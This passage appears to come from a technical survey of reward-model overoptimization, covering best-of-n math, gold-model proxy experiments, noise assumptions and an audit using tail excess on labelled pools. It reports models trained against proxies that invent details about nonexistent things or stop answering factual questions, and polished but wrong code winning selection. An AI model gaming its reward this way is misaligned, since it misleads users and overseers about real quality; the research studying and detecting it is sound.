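For a mean gap of 1, n* is about 7 if the spread gap is 0.5, about 260 if it is 0.3 and about 270,000 if it is 0.2. A small mistake in estimating the spreads therefore changes n* greatly. Yano and colleagues caution that n* is a rough scale for the crossover, not the best n. In the example above, with a spread gap of 0.5, direct calculation shows that accuracy peaks at about five draws, where 64% of winners are correct. It falls to about 50% at 64 draws, no better than a random pick, and to about 35% at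 256. If the standard deviation of wrong answers is 1.3 instead, which makes the spread gap 0.3, accuracy peaks at about 71% with around 16 draws and falls to about 64% at 256. Drawing n* candidates, about 260, would therefore go well past the best point.

### Is the noise independent of true value?

The strong assumption in S = R + noise is that the noise is independent of R. The equation alone assumes nothing, because one can always define the noise as S − R. The independence assumption came up in a LessWrong discussion, *on the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. One participant, a co-author of the threshold theorems, pointed out that selecting very hard on value plus error can still yield unlimited value. Another disliked the framing because it suggests that some of the true value survives everywhere in the proxy, merely disturbed by error. In a badly specified proxy, the true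 value might be lost entirely. For example, a confident tone might go with accuracy in ordinary answers but be unrelated to it among answers selected for sounding confident.

Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems not to hold in practice, and they warn that weaker assumptions that look sufficient often aren't. Their guarantee for light-tailed noise depends on independence, though their results on the KL penalty don't. An example shows how easily that guarantee can fail without it. Suppose true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within 1 of the average are scored with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 2, and all the others are scored perfectly. This proxy has smaller errors than one with the same noise everywhere, and none at all on the best outputs. But the highest scores go to middling outputs, because noise can raise only their scores. As the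 pool size n grows, the true value of the top-scored output approaches 1, although a pool of 10,000 typically contains an output close to 4. With the same noise everywhere, that true value would grow without limit.

We can use labels to test the assumption that the noise is independent of R. If it is, a better output clears any given score threshold at least as often as a worse one, because it needs less noise to reach it. The outputs above the threshold are then at least as good, on average, as the whole pool, so tail excess can't be negative, whatever the noise's distribution. Tail excess depends only on ranks, so a negative value counts against independence whatever units the score is in. The six negative values that Gui and colleagues found in code writing are therefore evidence, sampling error aside, that those reward models' errors depended on whether the code was correct. A positive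 tail excess would not be evidence that the errors were independent of correctness.

What dependence does to selection varies with its form. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, first took true value and noise to be normal with covariance c. The share of a lead in score that is real, at high scores, becomes

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

When c = 0, this is the shrinkage formula. If the two variances are equal, the share is one half for any c that leaves the score some variation. The share is negative only when c is below −a. For example, it is −¼ when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. When the share is negative, the calibration curve slopes downward along its whole length, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by assuming that true value varies more than the noise. Correlation between normal variables can't produce a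 curve that rises and then falls.

Their heavy-tailed example is worse. True value averages 1 and can't go below 0. With independent noise of the same tail, the average true value of the selected outputs would return to 1 as selection gets stronger, but here it falls to 0 because worse outputs tend to get larger errors. If the density of the noise falls as 1/x^b, the average true value of outputs scoring above m falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1). Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a lighter tail makes the decline faster, but this is true only if the score threshold, rather than the share of outputs selected, is the measure of selection strength. The share of outputs above m also falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), so for a small enough top share, the average true value is the same whatever b is. The weight of the tail therefore makes no difference to best-of-n with a large n in this example.

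Checking the mean and variance of a proxy's errors would not always reveal that the errors depend on true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a proxy whose errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but whose error tail gets slightly heavier as outputs get worse. As selection on this proxy grows stronger, the true value of the selected outputs falls without limit.

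Answers that are simply right or wrong require no assumption about noise. The odds that an answer with a given score is correct equal the odds in the whole pool multiplied by the ratio of how often correct answers get that score to how often wrong answers do. Gui and colleagues show that at extreme scores this ratio depends on which group's scores have the heavier tail. If the tails have the same shape, it depends on which group has the larger spread, and the higher average matters only if the spreads are also equal. Estimating the ratio requires labels on high-scoring answers, because swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" in a pool where half the answers are correct would invert the ratio without changing any score.

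## What happens when a large model stands in for the truth?

Human labels on thousands of top-scored outputs would cost too much for most experiments, so researchers often study overoptimization with a simulated truth. A large reward model, the gold model, takes the place of the people who label answers, and its scores count as true values. Such an experiment has five steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of answers to many prompts.
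2. The gold model scores both answers in each pair, and the one with the higher score counts as better.
3. The researchers train much smaller reward models, the proxies, on these comparisons. The proxies receive only the verdicts, not the gold scores.
4. The researchers select new answers by proxy score, or train a language model against the proxy.
5. The gold model scores the resulting answers, which shows whether true value kept rising as selection grew stronger.

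Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that the gold model should be much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully, and the simulated truth should likewise be too complex for the proxies. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU-hours, including writing the answers. The top one in 10,000 of these answers would still be 1,250 answers with known gold scores.

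### The original curves

The design comes from Gao and colleagues. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They dropped two even smaller proxies that did little better than chance. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers without noise, and the researchers used a tenth of these as a test set. Gold scores are in standard deviations from the starting model's average.

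Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The average gold score R followed one formula under best-of-n and another under reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between proxies and between the two methods. A larger α makes the early climb steeper, and a larger β makes the decline start sooner. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training examples.

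The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats). They then extended the experiment to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats), using the same pool to estimate the results for every smaller n. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to data they already had.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. The KL divergence there is 6.25 nats, and solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives n of about 1,400.

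| n | d | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Best-of-64 already gets 92% of the peak gain, and best-of-60,000 barely improves on it. Selection is still far better than a random pick, and by this formula the gain would disappear only at d = 5, or about 200 billion draws. The calibration curve falls near the top, but the tail excess stays positive over any share a team could realistically examine.

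The formula implies that the calibration curve in this example peaks at roughly the top one in 2,000 outputs. A team that labelled 300 answers at random would probably have none from past the peak, where the curve falls.

Results vary a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. In one case, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its highest-scored answer among 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, and that answer still ranked first among 1,000. Among 30,000, the highest-scored answer was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

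### Size and data

Gao and colleagues also varied one factor at a time. With the training data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies gave higher peaks, and α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, but β was smaller for larger ones, so larger proxies helped mostly by delaying and softening the decline.

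With a proxy of 12 million parameters, training on more comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though α and β followed no simple formula. Proxies of every size performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many different comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

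Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's weaknesses sooner. It started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Two sizes are a small sample, and newer results are less uniform. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. The proxies were language models that picked the better of two stories, either directly or after writing out some reasoning. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first, the two smallest writers were still near their peak gold ratings when the main runs ended at about 460 steps. The 4-billion writer peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion writer at around step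 130. Training steps don't measure KL divergence, so the largest writer may have changed faster. With a judge that picked directly, larger writers reached higher gold ratings.

Making the judge larger usually helped, even when it was already bigger than the writer, but higher accuracy didn't always help. A reasoning judge that agreed with the gold model on 79% of test pairs trained a better writer than a later version that agreed on 82%.

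### Selecting and training

As KL divergence from the starting model grows, reinforcement learning raises and then lowers gold scores more slowly than best-of-n does. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches only close to the starting model. In reinforcement learning, each step modifies the model produced by earlier steps, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly as the square of the number of steps.

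The reinforcement-learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). For α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence (d²) of about 20 nats. The formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

The same limit in nats therefore means something different for each method. The two methods look more alike when plotted against proxy score, though training starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and peaks at a higher gold score.

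Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but not the gold score. It had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their formula also suggests that collecting fresh labels during training should help, though they did not test this. Splitting a run into k rounds, each with a newly trained proxy, would add βd·log k to the final gold score if α and β stayed constant.

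More recent training runs have produced a plateau where the original curves fell. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores of two 8-billion-parameter gold models from different families. The language models and proxies had 1 to 2 billion parameters. Over 600 training steps, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score levelled off and fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. By the end, with both scores on a common scale, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score.

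Wang and colleagues credit the plateau to their KL penalty. The gold score fell by 0.067 in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty and by at most 0.007 in runs with stronger ones. These are small differences from single runs, so the explanation is plausible but not well tested.

The same experiment shows that two equally accurate proxies can make very different errors. One proxy came from the Qwen family of models and the other from Meta's Llama family, and both agreed with the gold scores on 79.8% of test pairs. When asked about studies, towns and companies that don't exist, models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Models trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17% and 30%, but they had largely stopped answering questions, leaving 67% and 98% of ordinary factual ones unanswered and typically explaining how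 to look the answer up.

### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true values of possible outputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence, and p the share of all possible outputs that are candidate answers to a given prompt. The gain in average true value over the starting model then satisfies

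gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound combines two limits. One comes from the KL divergence, since a model that moves only K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), even if the true values are known exactly.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, and on average at most 2pM of these are candidates for the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other output, so its expected true value is the average. Selection therefore can't do better than finding the best of about 2pM known candidates. The highest of that many normal draws is typically about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean, which gives the limit.

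Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and the amount of data are large. They conclude that K should grow like log(pM). Under best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the number of outputs worth drawing grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Setting p aside, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by a factor of only √2, or about 41%. Nobody knows p for a real task, so the rule describes how n should grow with the data but doesn't give a starting value.

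The theory also has no downturn, and the bound stays level when K exceeds log(pM). The proxy in the construction is the best possible estimate of true value given the comparisons, so choosing by it can't do harm on average. A trained network can be a worse estimate, so results with a real proxy may turn down well before the data limit.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, the experimenters recorded the highest average gold score at any n. A formula of the form a + b√(log M) fitted these peaks closely. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a formula using √M and 57.1% for one using M.

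A formula using log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Tests clearly favoured the square root only for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The data grew by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the results can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

The experiments did not test the advice about K directly. The researchers used gold scores to find the best n for each proxy. A team without a gold model would have to choose n some other way, and if it chose too high a value, its result would fall below the peak gold score.

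Wang and colleagues compared proxies trained on different amounts of data, using best-of-64 for each. The share of the gain in proxy score that was not real fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

### Noisy labels

A gold model that always marks its higher-scored answer as better is far more consistent than people. Coste and colleagues note that human labellers typically agree on only 60% to 75% of answer pairs, so they also ran their experiment with 25% of the labels flipped.

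Khalaf and colleagues used the same gold model and flipping rate, with proxies of 44 million parameters trained on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs. They trained four copies of each proxy and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Downturns occurred even with clean labels but were more pronounced with flipped labels and with fewer pairs. True value declined from the first extra draw with some proxies, while with others it stayed flat or fell at first and then rose at large n.

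A downturn can be completely invisible when the preference labels contain no added noise. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared human preferences with simulated preferences from GPT-4 alone and from 13 simulated annotators with added random noise. Stronger optimization first raised and then lowered the win rate under the human and noisy simulated preferences, but the win rate did not decline under the GPT-4 preferences. A team relying on the GPT-4 preferences would therefore have concluded that it could optimize for much longer. Random noise without the 13 annotators also seemed to produce a decline, though a weaker one.

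The kind of noise may matter as well as the amount. Flipping a random quarter of the labels reverses obvious choices as often as close ones, but people presumably disagree mostly about close ones. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested noise that flipped close pairs more often. It changed 33.6% of the labels, and the peak gold score still grew with M in much the same way.

### More than one turn

Khalaf and colleagues base their four possible patterns on a theorem that if true value has an upper and a lower limit, its average under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. If that holds, a team that saw the average rise and then fall could stop increasing n, because no larger n would do better.

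The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose all outputs in the bottom half of the ranking are correct, as are all those ranked between 0.99 and 0.9999, and every other output is wrong. The share of correct winners is then

V(n) = 0.5ⁿ + 0.9999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ

This falls from 51% at n = 1 to 7% at n = 6, climbs to 95% at about n = 460, and then drops to 37% at n = 10,000. The proof is wrong because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

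A weaker version does hold. If the calibration curve rises to a single peak and then falls, best-of-n performance can turn down only once. In the formula for the gain from one more draw, a rise or fall in the curve at rank u has weight uⁿ(1 − u), and each further draw multiplies that weight by u. Because u is larger past the peak, the falls there keep more of their weight than the rises before it, so once the gain becomes negative it stays negative.

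A team that sees true value drop after 32 draws can rule out a later recovery only by assuming that the curve has one peak. Khalaf and colleagues found late rises with trained proxies, so that assumption can fail.

### Errors that the gold model shares

The answer to the riddle about holes and water is a sponge, but Gao and colleagues' gold model scored that answer 0.48 and the pothole answer 0.55. By the gold model's scores, selection at 30,000 draws had found the best answer yet, though a person would say it had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the experiment does not cover the gap between the labels and what people actually want.

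Gold model errors that are unrelated to the proxy's scores average out over thousands of selected answers and leave the curve about right. But the proxy is trained on the gold model's labels, so it also learns the gold model's mistakes, and the experiment counts these as true value.

Suppose a gold score is the value to people plus the gold model's own error, and a proxy score is the gold score plus noise. Suppose also that the value, the error and the noise are independent and normal with the same variance. On average, two-thirds of an output's lead in proxy score is then a lead in gold score, but only one-third is a lead in value to people. If the gold model's errors were heavy-tailed and the value and noise were not, the gold score would keep climbing as selection grew stronger, while the value to people fell back to the average.

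A gold model can also undervalue good answers of an unfamiliar kind. If it does, the experiment will show a downturn that people judging the same answers wouldn't see.

Using several judges gives a partial check. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.925 between their two gold models, and two judges from another model family agreed with the combined gold score on 85% and 86% of test pairs. The researchers also found that, relative to gold scores, proxies rated answers from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than proxies from other families did. This advantage was already present in random answers and barely changed up to best-of-256, so it did not concentrate among the highest-scored answers. However, all of these judges are language models, and similar training could have caused them to miss the same errors.

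The story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues had less protection against shared errors, because the story-writing models, the proxies and the gold model all came from the Qwen3 family. The 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on Reddit votes on stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote those stories, so the figure doesn't show how well it judged stories from models trained to score well on a proxy. In one set of highly rated stories, 94% had the same opening line.

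The gold model usually gave higher ratings to writers trained against verdict-only judges than to those trained against reasoning judges. It was also a verdict-only judge, so it may have shared some of the other verdict-only judges' preferences. Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, each with one story from each kind of writer. It chose the story by the writer trained against a verdict-only judge 42 times, close to the 40 expected by chance.

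## How can a labelled pool show where the top goes wrong?

A gold model can share a proxy's mistakes and label a bad answer as good. Unit tests and answer keys are less prone to this, because a program that returns the wrong number fails its test even if its comments are well written. Gui and colleagues built an audit that uses labels from checks like these. It requires a pool of K language model outputs for each of a few hundred prompts, with a proxy score and a true value for every output. From that pool, a team can calculate how best-of-n would perform at any n up to K, and whether the highest-scored outputs are worse than average.

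### One pool gives every n

You can measure best-of-8 from one labelled pool of 32 outputs, without repeatedly drawing eight new outputs and labelling the one with the highest score. The pool contains about 10.5 million different sets of eight, and a short formula averages the label of the highest-scored output over all of them.

Number a prompt's outputs from 1 (lowest score) to K (highest), and let r_j be the true value of the output at position j. That output wins a draw of n if the draw includes it and takes the other n − 1 outputs from the j − 1 below it. There are C(j − 1, n − 1) such draws, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and C(K, n) draws in total. The winner's average true value is therefore

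V(n) = Σ r_j · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

where the sum runs over all K positions. Averaging V(n) over prompts gives the best-of-n curve for the whole task.

Suppose a pool has four outputs whose true values, from lowest score to highest, are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The table shows how much weight each output gets.

| n | Lowest (0) | Second (1) | Third (1) | Highest (0) | V(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
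| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Best-of-2 does no better than a random pick, because avoiding the bad output with the lowest proxy score helps exactly as much as favouring the bad one with the highest score hurts. Drawing more than two outputs lowers the expected true value. Gui and colleagues proved that, as the number of draws increases, the curve of expected true value changes direction no more often than the pool's true values do when sorted by proxy score.

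The formula was in use before the audit. *WebGPT* (2021) applied it using scores from a second reward model, trained on separate data, in place of true values. The resulting estimates predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, though the researchers expected them to become too optimistic at larger n. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) applied the formula to answers that are simply right or wrong.

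The estimate gets noisier as n approaches K, because it depends on fewer labels. The highest-scored output has weight n/K. In a pool of 32, it has half the weight at n = 16, and the top three together have 89%. At n = 32, the highest-scored output has all the weight, so the other 31 labels for that prompt contribute nothing.

### The steps of the audit

With 32 outputs per prompt, Gui and colleagues proceeded as follows:

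1. Rank the outputs within each prompt by proxy score.
2. Where several outputs have the same score, give each of them the average of their true values.
3. Average the true values at each rank over all prompts, which gives an estimate of the calibration curve Q(u).
4. Split the prompts into two halves. On the first half, calculate tail excess as the average of the top four outputs minus the average of all 32.
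5. If tail excess is negative, calculate V(n) on the first half for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32, and choose the best n as a cap. Otherwise keep n = 32.
6. On the second half, compare V at the cap with V(32). Then swap the halves and repeat.

These steps use only the order of the scores, as best-of-n does, so a team can compare two reward models without first putting their scores on a common scale.

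Answers have to be ranked within each prompt because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose all the answers to an easy problem are correct and score about 10, while all the answers to a hard problem are wrong and score about 5. If all the answers were ranked together, the top half would be entirely correct, but the reward model would be no help in choosing between two answers to the same problem.

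Tied scores are common enough to need a rule. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) stored scores in a 16-bit format and found that, on average, only 6% to 40% of the values in a prompt's pool were distinct. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) explains, for text-to-image models, that averaging tied outputs is equivalent to breaking ties at random. If the top two outputs in the pool of four had the same score, each would count as 0.5, and V(4) would be 0.5. Breaking the tie by position in the data file would make V(4) either 0 or 1, depending on which output came first.

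### Why the halves must be separate

Choosing a cap is also a selection by a noisy score, so it is subject to the winner's curse. Suppose that n made no difference and that each of the eight estimates of V(n) had an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest estimate would then be about 2.8 points too high on average, and a team that measured the benefit on the same prompts would report a gain that didn't exist. In practice, errors at neighbouring values of n are correlated because they come from the same labels, which reduces the overstatement but doesn't remove it. The second half of the prompts had no influence on the choice, so the gain measured there is right on average.

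*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies a similar problem in which a judge scores each candidate several times. Evaluating the winner with the same scores that picked it can overstate its expected score. One fresh score for the winner is enough to fix this.

Splitting leaves fewer prompts in each half, which makes the estimates noisier. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use all the prompts for both purposes and widen the margins of error instead. They estimate the gain over a single draw at every candidate n, and calculate lower confidence bounds that hold for all the candidates at once. Their rule picks the n with the highest lower bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, the chance of choosing an n that does worse than a single draw is at most a level set in advance, such as 5%.

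The method needs a true value for only one output per prompt, but it still provides little information about the highest-scored outputs. In a simulation, the 95% interval for V(n) was almost nine times as wide at n = 256 as at n = 8.

Khalaf and colleagues offer a third option, HedgeTune, which finds the n at which the slope of V(n) is zero. It provides no margin of error and relies on true value having only one turning point.

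### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Gui and colleagues ran the audit on the public data from Frick and colleagues, which has about 500 prompts per task. Four language models wrote the answers: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), following precise instructions (IFEval) and writing short Python functions (MBPP+). Thirteen reward models scored the answers to each task, which gave 65 pairs of a task and a reward model.

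The table shows the six pairs with negative tail excess, all on MBPP+. The drop is the fall in correctness from the best n to n = 32. The last column is the gain from the cap, with a 95% interval, measured on prompts not used to choose the cap. Both are in percentage points.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Drop | Gain from cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 | 5.9 (2.4 to 9.3) |
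| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 | 3.9 (0.1 to 7.8) |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 | 7.6 (3.0 to 11.9) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 | 17.1 (13.2 to 21.3) |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 | 16.5 (12.8 to 20.2) |

After a correction for testing so many pairs, the gains hold up for Eurus, Nemotron, InternLM2-7B and Starling, but not for the other two.

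The four reward models at the bottom of the table ranked right programs above wrong ones less often than a coin toss would. By the earlier formula for best-of-2, even a second draw makes the result worse, so the best cap is a single draw, which means not using the reward model. An ordinary accuracy test on these programs would have led to the same decision.

Only Eurus clearly shows the more deceptive pattern, in which a little selection helps and more selection hurts. The 95% interval for its drop is 1.8 to 10.0 points, after allowing for the peak being picked from the same data. Its tail excess of −1.4 would be weak evidence by itself, because the standard error with this many prompts is about one point. Most of the damage seems to come from the single highest-scored program, which is the only one selected at n = 32. Tail excess averages that program with the next three, which hides much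 of the problem. When it is computed over the top eight programs instead, tail excess for Eurus is +0.3.

Gui and colleagues checked how much the other results depend on such choices. All six values stayed negative when the team used only the top two programs, and one GPQA pair turned negative as well. The six values also stayed negative under 200 random ways of breaking ties. To test the audit itself, the team included a deliberately crude rule that favours long answers. This rule had negative tail excess on all five tasks, so the audit can detect failures outside code.

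The wrong programs that reached the top looked polished. They were typically about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and they more often parsed correctly, defined the requested function and had explanatory text around the code. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to contain repeated examples or assertions. These are only correlations, but the way the data was built may have contributed to them. Some models had been writing almost identical programs, so Frick and colleagues added an instruction to write comments explaining each part of the code. This made the answers more varied, but it also gave reward models more prose to judge that doesn't affect whether the code runs.

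### Tail excess against rank accuracy

Each of the 65 pairs had two held-out checks, one per half, for 130 in total. In nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA, the cap produced a gain whose 95% interval was entirely above zero. Gui and colleagues tested how well tail excess, measured on the opposite half, predicted which checks would show such a gain.

Low tail excess predicted the nine pairs very well, with an AUC of 0.983, which means that a random one of the nine had lower tail excess than a random one of the other 121 about 98% of the time. But low rank accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, and the interval for the difference, −0.003 to 0.042, includes zero. On average precision, which is more sensitive to false alarms when the cases are rare, tail excess scored 0.825 (interval 0.449 to 0.973) and rank accuracy scored 0.747. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the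 pairs as independent even though all 13 reward models scored the same answers.

The near-tie makes sense because the pairs in the table that did worst at the top also ranked poorly throughout, so either measure would find them. Tail excess should be more useful when rank accuracy is slightly above 50%, where it is hard to tell a weak but harmless reward model from a harmful one. For example, a Skywork reward model based on Gemma ordered only 53% of Frick and colleagues' GPQA pairs correctly, about the same as Eurus on code, but its tail excess on GPQA was positive.

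Unlike rank accuracy, tail excess and the pool curve also show which n to use. Capping n improved correctness by an average of 0.85 points over all 65 pairs, but nearly all of that came from the six failing pairs, which gained 9.2 points on average.

A gentler method did almost as well. It picks one of the 32 answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the score rank and λ is set using the first half of the prompts. This also gained 9.2 points on the six failing pairs. The similarity is unsurprising because both methods can reduce to a random pick, this one at λ = 0 and the cap at n = 1.

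### A failure in mathematics, and its controls

The public data can show that a reward model fails, but not why. For a more controlled test, Gui and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the reward model's input. They used the earlier pool, in which Qwen2.5-7B had written 256 answers to each mathematics problem from the MATH-500 set. In that pool, the Tulu reward model's tail excess turned negative when it received only the answers.

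The answer-only result may have arisen because a reward model can't judge an answer without knowing the question, or because removing the problem also changed the format. Reward models normally receive a conversation in which a user asks and an assistant replies, but in the answer-only version the answer appeared as the user's message. The researchers therefore added two controls that kept the normal format. One replaced each problem with "[Question omitted]", and the other paired each answer with the wrong problem. The table shows tail excess for the top one per cent and the drop from the best n to n = 256, both in percentage points.

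| Reward model | Input | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Drop (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Problem and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Tulu | Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Tulu | Problem omitted | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Tulu | Wrong problem | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Problem and answer | 81.2% | +8.4 | 256 | none |
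| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 79.9% | +10.1 | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Problem omitted | 79.2% | +8.9 | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Wrong problem | 63.9% | +0.5 | 8 | 2.3 (−0.3 to 4.8) |

With the normal format restored, Tulu did nearly as well when the problem was left out of its input as when it was included. Missing information therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the change of format is a likely cause. It is easy to make a mistake in how software formats a reward model's input, so an audit should use exactly the format that the finished system will use.

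The wrong problem did more harm than no problem. It brought Skywork's top one per cent down almost to the pool average, though this drop could be due to chance.

Tulu's answer-only failure wasn't confined to the extreme top either. A best n of 3 or 4 means the calibration curve turned at around the 75th percentile of scores. Formatting may also explain part of the failure. The answer checker looked for a final answer in a box, so it could have marked an answer with sound mathematics and no box as wrong. The top one per cent of answers were 2.6 points less likely than the others to have a box, but 8.4 points more likely when the problem was included.

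This was the only clear downturn among the 16 combinations of four reward models, two input formats and two problem sets. On the second set, GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, Tulu's answer-only drop was just 0.2 points.

### How far the results carry

Six failures on one coding task are too few to show that reward models fail on code in particular. The 13 reward models scored the same programs, so a peculiarity of those programs could affect all six results. Downturns also occur on GSM8K, a set of math problems. Schweisthal and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model to select answers from three language models, and in each case accuracy peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern. Gui and colleagues found no clear downturn on GSM8K with four other reward models, so the choice of reward model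 may matter more than the subject.

The reward models in the 65 pairs date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less prone to these failures. None of the 2025 Skywork reward models in the mathematics experiment showed a clear downturn. But newer ones can still fail. Yano and colleagues tested six reward models from near the top of the *RewardBench 2* ranking on problems with checkable answers, and found that best-of-n often improved slowly, levelled off or got worse.

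The sizes of the drops also depend on which prompts Frick and colleagues kept. They discarded nearly all prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. Selection can do little good or harm on such prompts. If half of a team's real prompts were like the discarded ones, a drop of 16 points in the data would be closer to 8 in use.

In these experiments, each answer's true value records only whether it is right or wrong. The pool formula works equally well with graded values, such as marks out of ten for an essay, but someone has to supply them. A task with 512 prompts and 32 answers to each needs 16,384 labels, which a test suite can produce easily but which would be expensive to get from human experts.

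The most serious limit is that the result depends on which model wrote the outputs. On MBPP+, Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 points for programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. Going from the best n to n = 32 lost 1.1 points with Llama's programs and 17.8 with Claude's. The overall tail excess of −1.4 is far from both models' values. The other five failing reward models also had positive tail excess with some writers and negative with others. A team that audited its reward model on Llama's programs and then used it to select Claude's would have expected a large benefit and got a large loss. The pool therefore has to come from the language model the team will use, and has to be replaced whenever that model changes.

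## How should a small budget of labels be spent?

A team that can afford only 500 or 600 expert labels cannot label a whole pool. The proxy can score every output, though, so the team can use score ranks to choose which outputs the experts label.

### Five labels or two hundred

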